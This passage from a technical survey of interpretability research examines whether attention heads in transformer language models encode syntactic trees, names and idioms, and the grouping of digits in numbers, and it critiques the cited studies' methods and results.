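$$p(i\mid j)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ij}+u_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ji}\Big)$$

where $\alpha^{k}_{ij}$ is the weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$ in head $k$. The parser learns two numbers for each head, $w_k$ and $u_k$, which set how much to trust its attention in each direction. A fuller version lets these numbers depend on the two words, so it can rely on the determiner head when one of the words is *the*. This version found 77% of links, far more than any single head, and clearly beat the same parser given attention from a BERT with mostly random weights.

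So BERT's heads together contain a lot of information about dependencies. But the parser learned from annotated sentences how to combine the heads, so its success doesn't show that BERT's later layers combine them in a similar way, or at all.

### Dependencies in other languages

English is an easy language for this kind of test because its word order is fairly fixed. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, built trees from the heads of multilingual BERT, a model from 2018, in 18 languages. They used translations of the same 1,000 sentences, so differences in content could not explain differences between languages. Their baseline links every word to its neighbours. The table gives the percentage of correct links for ten of the languages:

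| Language | Neighbouring words | Best head | Which head (layer-head) | Best head after training to parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 40 | 53 | 10-8 | 78 |
| German | 36 | 49 | 10-8 | 76 |
| Swedish | 39 | 51 | 10-8 | 74 |
| English | 36 | 47 | 10-8 | 71 |
| Korean | 55 | 64 | 9-2 | 64 |
| Turkish | 52 | 55 | 3-8 | 55 |
| Japanese | 43 | 45 | 2-3 | 42 |
| French | 40 | 41 | 2-3 | 45 |
| Italian | 40 | 41 | 6-4 | 58 |
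| Chinese | 41 | 42 | 2-3 | 38 |

The best head beat the baseline in all 18 languages, by 1 to 13 points. Head 10-8 was the best in seven of them, and the same head often followed a given relation in several languages. This is good evidence that some heads respond to grammar and have not just learned the typical distances between words in English. But in French and Italian, the best head beat the baseline by only one point. Ravishankar and colleagues could not identify what sets French apart.

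The last column shows the scores after training the whole model to parse. These scores are inflated because the test sentences come from the same treebanks as the training sentences. Still, heads can follow most of a dependency tree when training rewards it, at least in many languages, though ordinary training leaves them far short of that. Even updating only the matrices that produce the values raised the English score to 64%. Those matrices don't affect attention weights in their own layer, so the updates must have changed what later layers received.

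A smaller study of Brazilian Portuguese shows how easily a positional head can be mistaken for a grammatical one. In *Syntactic Analysis in Transformers through Attention Heads*, Oliveira, Claro and Cavalcante measured attention from subjects to verbs in 42 sentences, using BERTimbau (a Portuguese BERT from 2020) and multilingual BERT. They describe head 2-3 of BERTimbau as a general tracker of subjects and verbs. This head had the highest average attention in sentences such as *João chegou cedo* ("João arrived early"), where the verb comes right after the subject. It was not among the top three in passives such as *Uma bebida foi oferecida* ("A drink was offered"), where *foi* separates *bebida* from the main verb. When the verb came first, as in *Chegou João*, two other heads ranked highest, with average weights above 0.99.

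This is what we would expect if head 2-3 attends to the next word and the other two attend to the previous one. The tree scores also fit this explanation. All three heads scored 0.4579, as did the heads with the same numbers in multilingual BERT. A next-word head and a previous-word head produce the same tree if we ignore direction, since both link each word to its neighbours. Oliveira and colleagues did not compare the heads with a positional baseline, which would have revealed this. In the 18-language study, head 2-3 of multilingual BERT scored highest in only four languages, and in those its score was only one or two points above the neighbouring-words baseline.

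### Phrases that share a target

The other approach is to look for spans. Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, examined models that translated between English, German and French, each with 96 heads in its encoder. In about two-thirds of the heads, they saw runs of neighbouring tokens that all attended to the same token. Mareček and Rosa called this pattern a balustrade because the runs appear as vertical bars in an attention plot. Many of the runs matched phrases, such as a noun with its article or a clause between two commas. Longer runs often contained shorter ones from other heads, much as long phrases contain shorter ones.

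To test this impression, they gave each run a score based on its average attention weight, added up the scores from all the heads, and searched for the tree with the best total. They compared it with the output of a standard parser:

| Language | Best balanced tree | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.8 | 22.3 | 32.6–32.8 |
| German | 34.8 | 29.3 | 42.6–43.6 |
| French | 31.3 | 25.3 | 41.9–44.2 |

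All of these are F1 scores. The trained models clearly beat both baselines, but the comparison has no right-branching baseline. Mareček and Rosa attribute the lower English scores mostly to strongly right-branching parse trees, so such a baseline might well have beaten the trained models on English. Their scoring also counts the pieces of a split word as a phrase, which gives heads some credit for joining pieces into words. Because the trees combine all the heads, they can't show that any single head marks phrases.

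Some of the balustrades also have a simpler explanation. Mareček and Rosa noted that the shared target of a long run is often a punctuation mark or a conjunction. Suppose a head in a GPT-style model always attends to the most recent comma. In the example sentence, every token from *the press* to *1848* would then attend to the comma after *By and large*, so the clause would look like a group even though the head only needs to find the comma. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes similar behaviour in a small language model, where one pair of components in the query and key weights accounts for much of the attention to earlier full stops, commas and line breaks. This behaviour extends across most heads in the layer. Punctuation is useful information because it often marks the edge of a clause, but it won't separate *the press* from *mocked* within the clause.

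### Phrase trees from BERT and GPT-2

In 2020, Kim and colleagues applied their phrase-tree method, which cuts a sentence at the largest syntactic distance, to the best head or layer of several models from 2018 and 2019, including BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, used the same method on every head of BERT and RoBERTa. Both tested on the same section of *Wall Street Journal* text. In the table, the first column is F1 for whole trees and the others show the percentage of phrases of each type that the tree contains:

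| Source of the tree | F1 | Noun phrases | Prepositional phrases | Adverb phrases | Verb phrases | Subordinate clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.1 | 23 | 18 | 28 | 12 | 8 |
| Right-branching rule | 39.4 | 24 | 42 | 38 | 71 | 68 |
| BERT-base, average of one layer | 32.4 | 42 | 31 | 63 | 28 | 28 |
| GPT-2 medium, one head | 39.4 | 51 | 67 | 44 | 21 | 41 |
| XLNet-base, average of one layer | 40.1 | 56 | 38 | 68 | 26 | 35 |
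| BERT-base, best head for each column (Luo) | 39.5 | 46 | 57 | 65 | 69 | 67 |

The GPT-2 head ties with the right-branching rule overall, but the two produce very different trees. The head finds 67% of prepositional phrases and 51% of noun phrases, both well above the rule's scores, but only 21% of verb phrases, compared with the rule's 71%. The rule does well on verb phrases because they usually run to the end of the clause in English. We saw earlier that a head in a GPT-style model can produce right-branching trees just by spreading its attention evenly. This head's low score on verb phrases shows that it isn't doing that, so it has learned something about shorter phrases.

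Luo's figures need more caution because the method biases the heads towards the rule. It adds a bonus to each distance, largest at the start of the sentence and falling to zero at the end. If all of a head's distances were equal, this bonus alone would produce a right-branching tree. Even with the bonus, BERT's best single head scored 39.47 and RoBERTa's 39.60, against 39.46 for the rule. The bonus probably explains why the verb-phrase score is so much higher than in the other rows. The last row also combines different heads, so no single head finds 65% of adverb phrases and 69% of verb phrases.

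When Kim and colleagues added the bonus, XLNet's F1 rose from 40.1 to 48.3 and BERT-base's from 32.4 to 42.3, mostly because of better identification of verb phrases and subordinate clauses. The bonus would have helped much less if the heads' attention weights had already captured those large units.

The model may also represent more about phrases than its attention weights show. Kim and colleagues trained a simple linear function on annotated trees to predict phrase boundaries from XLNet's vectors, and it scored an F1 of 65.1. The same function scored 41.2 on a network with random weights, so a good part of the score comes from training the function on annotated trees. The other 24 points or so must come from what XLNet had learned.

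Combining heads produces better phrase trees than choosing a single head, as it does for dependency trees. When Kim and colleagues added the bonus, averaging a layer's heads gave the best result in most models. In *Multilingual Chart-based Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models*, Kim, Li and Lee (2020) combined the best heads of multilingual models and obtained non-trivial phrase trees in nine languages. Some heads were sensitive to syntax in every language. But the results depend on how the heads are chosen. With the annotation-free ranking method in *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads*, choosing heads with sentences in the target language produced considerably worse trees than choosing them with English sentences.

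Luo also tested whether the heads that produce good trees matter to the model, by removing the heads with the best or worst trees from every layer. On a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, BERT's accuracy stayed above 80% without the seven worst heads per layer, over 10 points higher than without the seven best. But in RoBERTa, removing up to six of the worst heads per layer reduced performance on that task more than removing the same number of the best. So the BERT result doesn't generalise even to a closely related model, and heads with good trees may matter to BERT for some reason other than their trees.

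### Evidence from newer models

Most of this evidence concerns small models that few people use any more. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models, with a cut-off in July 2025. BERT accounted for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants included. Of the papers, 69% tested only English, and 28% focused solely on left-to-right models such as GPT and Llama.

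In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 79% of 140 papers that looked inside models reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. That figure reflects the papers' own conclusions, and the reviewers found the methods too varied to combine the results into an account of the mechanisms. They also report that 81% of the work is purely observational, so the heads it describes could attend to the right words without contributing much.

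There is good evidence that recent GPT-style models represent clause boundaries in their vectors. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) tested 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families. It used probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's vectors, to measure the separation between a question word such as *what* and the subject of an embedded clause. In all 13 models, the separation was largest when the embedded clause was finite, meaning that its verb has a tense. The effect was significant in a median of 94% of layers. But each vector mixes the output of every earlier head and MLP, so the result doesn't show which components put the boundary there.

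In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested how much each head and MLP in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model contributes to sentence changes, such as turning *The scientist discovered the formula* into *The formula was discovered by the scientist*. They set the output of each component to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct next word fell. Several heads contributed to every kind of change, and no single head was a bottleneck. In total, MLPs accounted for 65% of the effect and attention for 35%.

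The 35% figure for heads may be too low. Chen and colleagues removed heads one at a time but removed MLPs as whole blocks, so they could have missed much of the effect of heads that share a job, as the three heads in Busigin and Pinter's experiments do. Removing an early MLP can also damage almost any prediction, whether or not it involves grammar. The 65% to 35% split is therefore a rough guide at best. The absence of a bottleneck does fit the earlier findings from BERT.

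A translation study seems to contradict this. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) looked for the point at which a model determines the word order of its translation. In one example, the model was about to translate *green car* into French, which puts the noun first (*voiture verte*). The researchers patched in activations from a run translating *red chair* into Dutch, which puts the adjective first (*rode stoel*). At layer 14 of Llama 3 8B, the patch made the model favour *verte*. The word was still French and described the green car, but its position followed Dutch order.

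They then patched the heads of the critical layer separately and scored each head $h$ by

$$R(h,t)=\frac{P(t\mid \text{patch } h)}{\text{average of } P(t\mid \text{patch } h') \text{ over all heads } h' \text{ in the layer}}$$

where $t$ is a word that fits the new word order. One head stood out in Llama 3 and one in Aya Expanse, a multilingual model of the same size, with ratios of up to about 3 to 5. In the smaller mGPT, several heads shared the effect. The highest ratio there was about 1.44, and that head also influenced which language the model chose.

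The effects were small in absolute terms. For noun phrases, patching a whole layer raised the probability of words like *verte* by at most 0.09 on average in Llama 3, 0.10 in Aya Expanse and 0.02 in mGPT. A head can therefore have a ratio of 5 and still change the probability very little. In a follow-up test, the Llama 3 and Aya Expanse heads had no clear effect on word order when the models translated into German.

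The two studies are compatible, because a head can influence a choice without being necessary for it. The translation result also provides little evidence about grouping. *Voiture verte* and *groene auto* are both noun phrases made of a noun and an adjective, in different orders. A head that favours the adjective as the next word doesn't necessarily group the two words into a phrase.

### Phrases or a few short links?

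These results could mean that heads encode phrases, imperfectly and with the work divided among them. They could instead mean that heads encode a few common relations between words, and that phrases appear in the results because they contain those relations.

The accuracies Clark and colleagues reported show how the second reading would work in the example sentence. To recover *the preposterous plan*, BERT needs the link from determiner to noun and the link from adjective to noun. If errors are independent, both links are right 0.943 × 0.756 = 71% of the time. Adding *of 1848* requires two more links and lowers the figure to 36%, and adding *mocked* lowers it to 31%. A different head is best at each of these five links. BERT would therefore recover short phrases fairly well and long ones badly, without any head representing a span.

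The phrase trees show roughly that. Attention does best on noun, prepositional and adverb phrases, which tend to be short. It does worst on verb phrases and clauses, where it falls far behind the right-branching rule unless researchers add a bonus. If heads encoded phrases as such, we would expect them to do better on these longer units, which are just as important to the grammar.

Single words may explain some of the success even with short phrases. In sentences with adjective and adverb phrases, Kim and colleagues found that words such as *ago*, *too* and *far* had attention patterns different enough from their neighbours' for the method to place a cut. Articles and prepositions could have the same effect, since they usually come first in noun and prepositional phrases. This might account for much of the GPT-2 head's 67%.

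The second reading has limits too. The links don't depend only on distance, because the best heads for objects and determiners beat any fixed offset by more than 40 points, and some heads follow the same relation across languages with different word orders. The pooled trees and the clause boundaries in newer models also suggest that models build larger units somewhere. No head marks these units, and a large share of the causal effect is in MLPs, so the most likely account is that heads supply individual links and that the larger units form in the residual stream from the output of many components.

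Subject-verb agreement would allow a more direct test. In *the plans of the minister were preposterous*, the model has to choose *were* to match *plans*, although *minister* is closer. Researchers could block the links inside *the plans of the minister*, then block the same number of equally long links elsewhere, and compare how often the model wrongly prefers *was*. If only the links inside the phrase mattered, researchers could restore those links one relation at a time to see whether the link between *plans* and *were* is enough or the model needs the whole phrase.

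## Do heads treat names and fixed expressions as single units?

Language models build combined representations of many names and idioms, usually at the last token and in the first few layers, and some heads contribute to this. But nearly all the expressions researchers have tested are also common word sequences, so it is unclear whether heads link the words because they form one concept or only because they often occur together.

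### Units that only meaning marks

The later pieces of a split word have no space in front of them, and a head could use this to join them. But every token in *kick the bucket* is a word with a space in front, and the phrase has the same grammar as *wash the bucket*. Only the meaning "to die" makes it a unit, and it has that meaning only in some contexts. If someone kicks the bucket and water spills out, the phrase is an ordinary verb and its object.

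Linguists call a sequence that acts as one item of vocabulary a multiword expression. Some are easier to recognize than others because they contain clues, such as the odd grammar of *by and large* or the capital letters that mark *Neil Young* as a name. But when a GPT-style model has processed only *New York*, the capitals don't indicate whether *Film Festival* will follow.

These expressions also have no single-token version. Busigin and Pinter could compare *po* + *or* with the single token *poor*, but researchers studying *kick the bucket* have to compare it with a paraphrase or look for indirect signs that heads treat it as a unit.

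### When the parts of a name become unreadable

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found one such sign in Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B. They trained linear probes to take a token's vector after a given layer and predict either that token or one of its neighbours. At the last token of a name, the probes became much less accurate in the early layers at predicting that token and the ones before it. After a few layers, for example, a probe would struggle to identify *Star*, or even *Wars* itself, from the vector at *Wars* in *Star Wars*. The last tokens of split words showed a similar drop. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names, and other tokens showed no sharp drop.

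Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure, which may be too strong a term. Kaplan and colleagues got Llama 2-7B to write out most split words from the last piece's vector alone, so this vector still holds enough information to identify all the pieces, probably in a form that these probes can't decode.

To find units from this signal, Feucht and colleagues gave every sequence of $n$ tokens, from position $p$ to position $q$, an erasure score:

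$$\psi=\frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0)+\sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1}s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big)$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at token $t$ assigns to the correct token $i$ places away. The sign $s$ is +1 if that token is inside the sequence and −1 if it is outside. Suppose *Neil Young* is two tokens, and the probability at *Young* falls by 0.8 for *Neil* and by 0.7 for *Young*. The other three probabilities are for tokens before the name, and each falls by 0.1. The score is then (0.7 + 0.8 − 0.3)/5 = 0.24. The negative sign stops the method from choosing part of a longer unit, such as the last two pieces of *Cal* + *g* + *ary*.

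Their algorithm scores every possible sequence in a document and keeps the one with the highest score. It then repeatedly keeps the next-highest-scoring sequence that doesn't overlap with any already chosen, until it has covered the whole text.

On 500 Wikipedia articles, this produced about 1,800 recurring multi-token sequences from Llama 2-7B. Of these, 30.6% were split words and 14.3% were names. Recall was only 1.6% for each, partly because the list left out sequences that appeared just once. *North Dakota* and *Czech Republic* scored highly, but so did *enn State*, *the Park* and *began operations*. In Llama 3-8B, whose tokenizer has a much larger vocabulary and splits fewer words, only 5% of the sequences were split words or names. Others included common phrases such as *gold medalists* and *by per capita income*.

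The score is also hard to interpret. Under the published formula, complete erasure within a two-token sequence can add at most 0.4 to the score, but *storm* scored 0.72 in Llama 2-7B. For the score to be that high, the tokens before the word would have to become easier to read. Feucht and colleagues also give *break a leg* as an example of the units they have in mind, but they measured precision and recall only for words and names, not idioms.

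Because the probes read the residual stream, they show erasure layer by layer but not which heads or MLPs cause it.

The same limit applies to *ToMMeR*, in which Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small probe to mark the start and end of names and other terms. Using vectors from Llama 3.2 1B, the probe found 93% of the annotated names in 13 datasets, and it worked nearly as well after the first layer as after any later one. A single layer can do little complex processing, so simple clues such as capital letters may explain much of the result. In a separate multilingual dataset, the probe found 84–91% of the annotated names in four European languages but only 41% in Chinese, which has no capitals. Morand and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in tokenization and syntax and to Llama's focus on English.

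They also found that probes for different models mostly agree on where names begin and end, and concluded that the models share a notion of a name. But all the probes learned from the same GPT-3.5-generated annotations, which may explain some of the agreement.

### Finding names from attention weights

Popovič and Färber (2024), in *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, came closer to testing heads. They wanted to label names while a model generates text, without running a second model. One probe predicts a type, such as person or place, from a token's vector. Another takes the attention weights between two tokens from every head in every layer and predicts whether a name starts at the first token and ends just before the second. Including the token after the name helps the probe tell *New York* from the beginning of *New York Film Festival*.

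Adding the spans from the attention probe raised the validation F1 on news text from 71.1, achieved by labelling each token separately with GPT-2 XL, to 90.5. On a more varied collection, validation F1 rose from 64.4 to 79.4. On the news test set, the best version scored 85.1, compared with 94.6 for a system built specifically for the task.

The results also suggest that the information is spread over many heads:

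| Model | Attention heads | F1 on news text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 81.7 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 82.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 84.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 83.9 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,200 | 85.1 |

More than tripling the number of parameters made little difference when the number of heads stayed the same. If one head marked names reliably, we would expect hundreds of extra heads to help less than they did. However, the models with more heads also have more layers, so depth may explain part of the benefit.

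Like Clark and colleagues' parser, the probe doesn't show that the model itself combines the heads in this way. The pattern it learned also worked less well on text that GPT-2 XL had generated. The system's recall fell from 79% to 65% on that text, and Popovič and Färber traced the whole loss to the attention probe. Training the probe on generated text fixed most of the problem. If a head always joined the words of a name, the probe's performance should not depend so much on where the text came from.

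### Heads that copy whole concepts

The best evidence that particular heads handle whole units comes from studies of copying. Earlier work had identified induction heads, which find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words and names instead of single tokens. They studied Llama 2-7B and three other models of similar size.

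Their test used random tokens followed by a name or word of several tokens, such as *w* + *ax* + *wing*. The prompt then repeated the random tokens and added only *w*, so the model should predict *ax*. In a second version, they replaced the first half of the prompt with different random tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They then patched each head's output from the original prompt into this version, at the position just before the final *w*. A head that copies one token at a time would carry only *w* from that position, which the prompt already contains, so a head that makes *ax* more likely must carry information about the rest of the word.

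Some heads did this, and most of these concept-copying heads were different from the token-copying heads, which copied single random tokens. Before copying *windowpane*, the token-copying heads attended to its first token, *window*, while the concept-copying heads attended to its last, *ane*.

When random tokens replaced the word, the largest effect on the second token was at least three times smaller. This rules out the possibility that the heads simply copy any run of tokens. It doesn't prove that they carry the complete word, because a vague hint such as "bird" might be enough for the model to continue *w* with *ax*, and no such hint could help with random tokens.

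The ablations are more convincing. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and asked for a second list in the same order, such as the translations. They then replaced the outputs of the top-scoring heads with average values. In Llama 2-7B, the results were:

| Task | Concept-copying heads removed | Token-copying heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms or antonyms | Much worse | Little change |
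| Copying random tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

Each set of heads can do something the other can't, but either set is enough to copy ordinary English. When the researchers removed 32 token-copying heads from Llama 2-7B and asked it to repeat a sentence, it kept the meaning but changed the wording. Llama 3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a shorter equivalent. The separation between the two sets was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

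Another experiment shows that the heads carry meaning rather than a stored sequence of tokens. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept-copying heads while Llama 2-7B translated a word such as *child* from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for *child*. A follow-up paper, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025), used the weights of these heads to transform word vectors. Sums such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* = *Beijing* were then correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the original vectors.

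However, these heads read from the end of a word or name, where earlier components have already gathered the information, rather than grouping the tokens themselves as subword-merging heads do. The ablations also produced a similar but weaker separation for single-token words, so the heads seem to move meanings whether or not a word has several parts. The scores come from names and words, so they don't show whether the same heads would copy *kick the bucket* as a unit.

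### Idioms in translation models

Idioms are a harder test because the same words can be a unit in one sentence and not in another. In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) used this difference to study models that translate English into seven European languages. They took about 37,000 sentences containing 1,482 idioms, with each use marked by annotators as figurative or literal. They also checked whether each translation was word for word or a paraphrase.

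The models translated 76–82% of the figurative uses word for word. Even so, the idiom's words attended more to one another and less to the rest of the sentence in figurative uses than in literal ones. The difference was larger when the model paraphrased the idiom, and it appeared in all seven languages. Blocking attention to a noun in the idiom also changed the vectors of the idiom's other words more in figurative uses, so the attention among these words had some effect.

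Figurative and literal uses might differ because of a confound such as idiom length, so Dankers and colleagues repeated the analysis controlling for the number of tokens, and again with only idioms that occur both figuratively and literally. The pattern remained in both checks. The second is especially useful because an idiom's words occur together equally often, however a particular sentence uses them.

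Dankers and colleagues then tried to stop the model from paraphrasing idioms. They trained classifiers to predict from an idiom's vectors whether the model would paraphrase it, and removed the information that the classifiers used. Depending on the language, 27–40% of the paraphrases became word-for-word translations, and attention within the idiom fell. They take this as confirmation that attention and paraphrasing are causally connected.

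The paper's control experiment weakens that conclusion. Removing information about whether the idiom's words were common or rare had nearly the same effect, at 27–34%, and in German and Swedish the two results were identical. Almost any damage to the vectors may make these models return to a literal translation. The experiment also changed attention and translation together, so it can't show that one caused the other. And because the attention results pool the heads, they don't show whether a few heads or many link the words of an idiom.

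### Idiom heads in GPT-style models

Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, searched for individual heads that process idioms in Gemma 2-2B, an open model from 2024. The study compared each idiom with an altered version that has only a literal meaning, such as *a piece of cake* with *a slice of cake*. By the fifth layer, the final vector of *That was a piece of cake* had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that of *That was easy*, while the altered versions stayed below about 0.45. Gomes then replaced connections in the model's run on the idiom, one at a time, with those from its run on the altered version, to see which ones the figurative meaning depended on.

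Nearly all the exchange between tokens took place at the idiom's last token, as we would expect in a model that can't look ahead. Head 0 of layer 2, counting from zero, mattered for six of the eight idioms. To see how it recognises them, Gomes calculated the dot products between its queries and keys for four idioms with the same grammar:

| Query from ↓, key from → | *kicked* | *hit* | *missed* | *faced* |
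|---|---|---|---|---|
| *bucket* | **72** | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| *sack* | 14 | **81** | 25 | 44 |
| *boat* | 18 | 6 | **70** | 8 |
| *music* | 8 | 40 | 0 | **81** |

The bold numbers are for real idioms, and each is well above the others in its row. The head seems to have learned particular pairs of words. It can't be a previous-token head, because *the* stands between the two words in each pair. It also doesn't detect idioms in general, because a general signal for "part of an idiom" would make *boat* match *faced* as well as *missed*.

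It is less clear whether those pairs have to be idioms. Replacing *bucket* with *buckets* or *pail* lowered the match with *kicked* only from 72 to 66, although *kicked the pail* has no figurative meaning. Replacing *music* in the same way lowered the match with *faced* from 81 to −3. Gomes didn't test common literal phrases such as *opened the door*, and if the head links those just as strongly, "idiom head" is the wrong name for it.

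Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, put 245 idioms that also make sense literally into sentences such as *He would kick the bucket because he was so* and measured what the model predicted next. A continuation like *old* or *sick* shows a figurative reading, and *angry* or *mad* a literal one. They then removed each head of Llama 3.2 1B in turn at the idiom's tokens, and selected 20 whose removal made figurative continuations less likely and literal ones more likely. Early attention layers mattered much more for idioms than for paraphrases such as *He would die*, so the effect isn't just general damage to the sentence.

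To test whether these components were enough to produce the figurative reading, Oh and colleagues patched them from the idiom sentence into a literal paraphrase with *kick the container*. The total probability of the figurative continuations rose by 0.17 on average, while patching random components had almost no effect. But the patch included early MLPs as well as the 20 heads, so the result doesn't show what the heads contribute. Early components also carry information about which word is present, so the patch may simply have replaced *container* with *bucket* in the model's representation, and later components may then have produced the figurative reading.

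The model also keeps an idiom's literal reading when it recognises the idiom, so it doesn't reduce the words to a single unit and discard them. Oh and colleagues found that from about layer 4, the vector at *because*, just after the idiom, leans towards the figurative meaning, while a more direct route to the final prediction favours the literal one.

*G-IdiomAlign* (2026) ranks the heads of Qwen3-8B by how much they attend to an idiom while the model writes its answer. The top-ranked heads read from the idiom, but they may not be the heads that link its words.

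### Common sequences or single concepts?

*Characterizing Idioms* (2021) separates two properties that these studies tend to mix. One is contingency, or how strongly words tend to occur together. The other is conventionality, or whether each word has its usual meaning. Idioms have high contingency and low conventionality, while a phrase such as *salt and pepper* is high on both. The two explanations for a head's behaviour therefore make different predictions:

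| Sequence | Head that links words that occur together | Head that links words forming one concept |
|---|---|---|
| *kick the bucket*, meaning "die" | Links | Links |
| *kick the bucket*, with a real bucket | Links | Doesn't link |
| *salt and pepper* | Links | Doesn't link |
| *Orla Brusk*, an invented name | Doesn't link | Links |
| *wash the bucket* | Doesn't link | Doesn't link |

Most of the evidence compares the first row with the last, where the predictions agree. Changing *piece of cake* to *slice of cake* removes the figurative meaning but also makes the sequence less common. Feucht and colleagues' control for their copying heads has the same problem, because it uses random tokens, which are neither common nor meaningful. Their erasure study used only well-known names, and they list invented towns and people who aren't famous as untested.

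Dankers and colleagues' comparison of figurative and literal uses is the main exception, since it covers the first two rows. Its results favour meaning, at least in translation models from before 2022 and for attention pooled across heads. Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis*, also found that frequency alone doesn't explain how models' representations of idioms settle during training. The predictability of the last word mattered too, as did how much the individual words contributed to the figurative meaning. But they measured the vectors of whole sentences, so we can't infer from their result what heads respond to.

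Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models*, trained a small add-on that replaces common sequences of two to four tokens with one vector each. With Llama 3.1 8B, it shortened the input by 38%, and the model's top prediction for the next token stayed the same 79% of the time. So a model can often work with one vector for a common sequence. But the add-on merges the tokens before the first layer, so the result doesn't show whether the model's own heads join them. Lan and colleagues also chose the sequences purely by frequency. Comparing idioms with equally common literal phrases would have shown whether units of meaning are easier to merge.

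Heads may not need to distinguish literal from figurative uses. As with split words, an early head could move information from *kicked* to *bucket* whenever the two occur together, and the MLPs could then determine which meaning applies. That would explain why Gomes's head responds to *pail*, and why removing early MLPs in Oh and colleagues' experiments also weakened the figurative reading. The translation models fit this account less well, because their attention differs between the two readings. However, their encoders can read the whole sentence in both directions, so by the later layers the words' vectors may already reflect the figurative meaning, and the stronger attention could be a result of recognising the idiom instead of its cause.

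## Do heads group the digits of a number?

Attention carries information about the earlier digits of a number to its last token, but there is little evidence about which heads do this or whether they treat a number differently from any other run of tokens. Most causal experiments concern later steps, such as comparing two years or adding two numbers. One suggests that models read digits separately when they calculate, without first joining them as they join the pieces of a word.

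### How tokenizers cut numbers

Byte-pair encoding treats digits like letters and merges frequent strings into tokens. According to *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), 710 can have its own token in GPT-3's tokenizer while 711 has none. Newer tokenizers mostly follow a fixed rule. Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). GPT-style tokenizers cut longer numbers into chunks of three from the left, although cutting from the right would match the commas people write in large numbers.

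The choice determines which attention links the last token of 12345 needs:

| Tokenization | Tokens | Links to the last token | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | from 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 × 10,000 + 2 × 1,000 + 3 × 100 + 4 × 10 + 5 |
| Chunks from the left | 123 / 45 | from 123 | 123 × 100 + 45 |
| Chunks from the right | 12 / 345 | from 12 | 12 × 1,000 + 345 |

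If each digit is a separate token, the last token can get information from the other four directly, or the information can pass from one token to the next, as in longer words, which would take at least four layers. If the digits are grouped into chunks, the last token only needs information from the token before it.

A drawback of chunking from the left is that the first chunk's place value depends on the length of the last chunk. In 12345, the chunk 123 means 123 hundreds, while in 123456 it means 123 thousands. This can misalign the chunks in addition. The sum 12345 + 98765 = 111110 becomes 123/45 + 987/65 = 111/110, where the first chunk is in hundreds in the inputs but in thousands in the answer. Chunking from the right aligns all three numbers.

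Singh and Strouse added commas to numbers of seven to nine digits so that the tokenizer would split them into groups of three from the right. Accuracy on addition rose from 75.6% to 97.8% in GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% in GPT-4 (both March 2023 versions). Other separators worked about as well as commas, but separators that kept the grouping from the left didn't help. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of sums right when the answer was longer than both inputs. Its wrong answers nearly always had the first three digits right and an error in the fourth, the first digit of the second output token.

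### Why order matters more than in a word

If $d_k$ is the digit $k$ places from the right, a number's value is

$$n=\sum_k d_k\,10^k$$

A GPT-style model can't know the place of a digit when it first reads it. At the 2 in 12345, the number so far is 12, and the 2 counts units. Each further digit multiplies what came before by ten:

$$v_{\text{new}}=10\,v_{\text{old}}+d$$

Chunks of digits have the same problem. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) notes that a model has to infer from the chunk's position whether 123 stands for 123, 123,000 or 123,000,000.

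The tokens *prep*, *ost* and *erous* form a word in only one order, so a head could mix them, lose the order, and still leave enough information to identify *preposterous*. This wouldn't work for digits, which form a valid number in any order. Suppose a first-layer head at the 5 in 12345 gives each earlier digit a weight of 0.25. In a model with rotary encoding, position affects the queries and keys but not the values, so the head would write the same vector for 43215.

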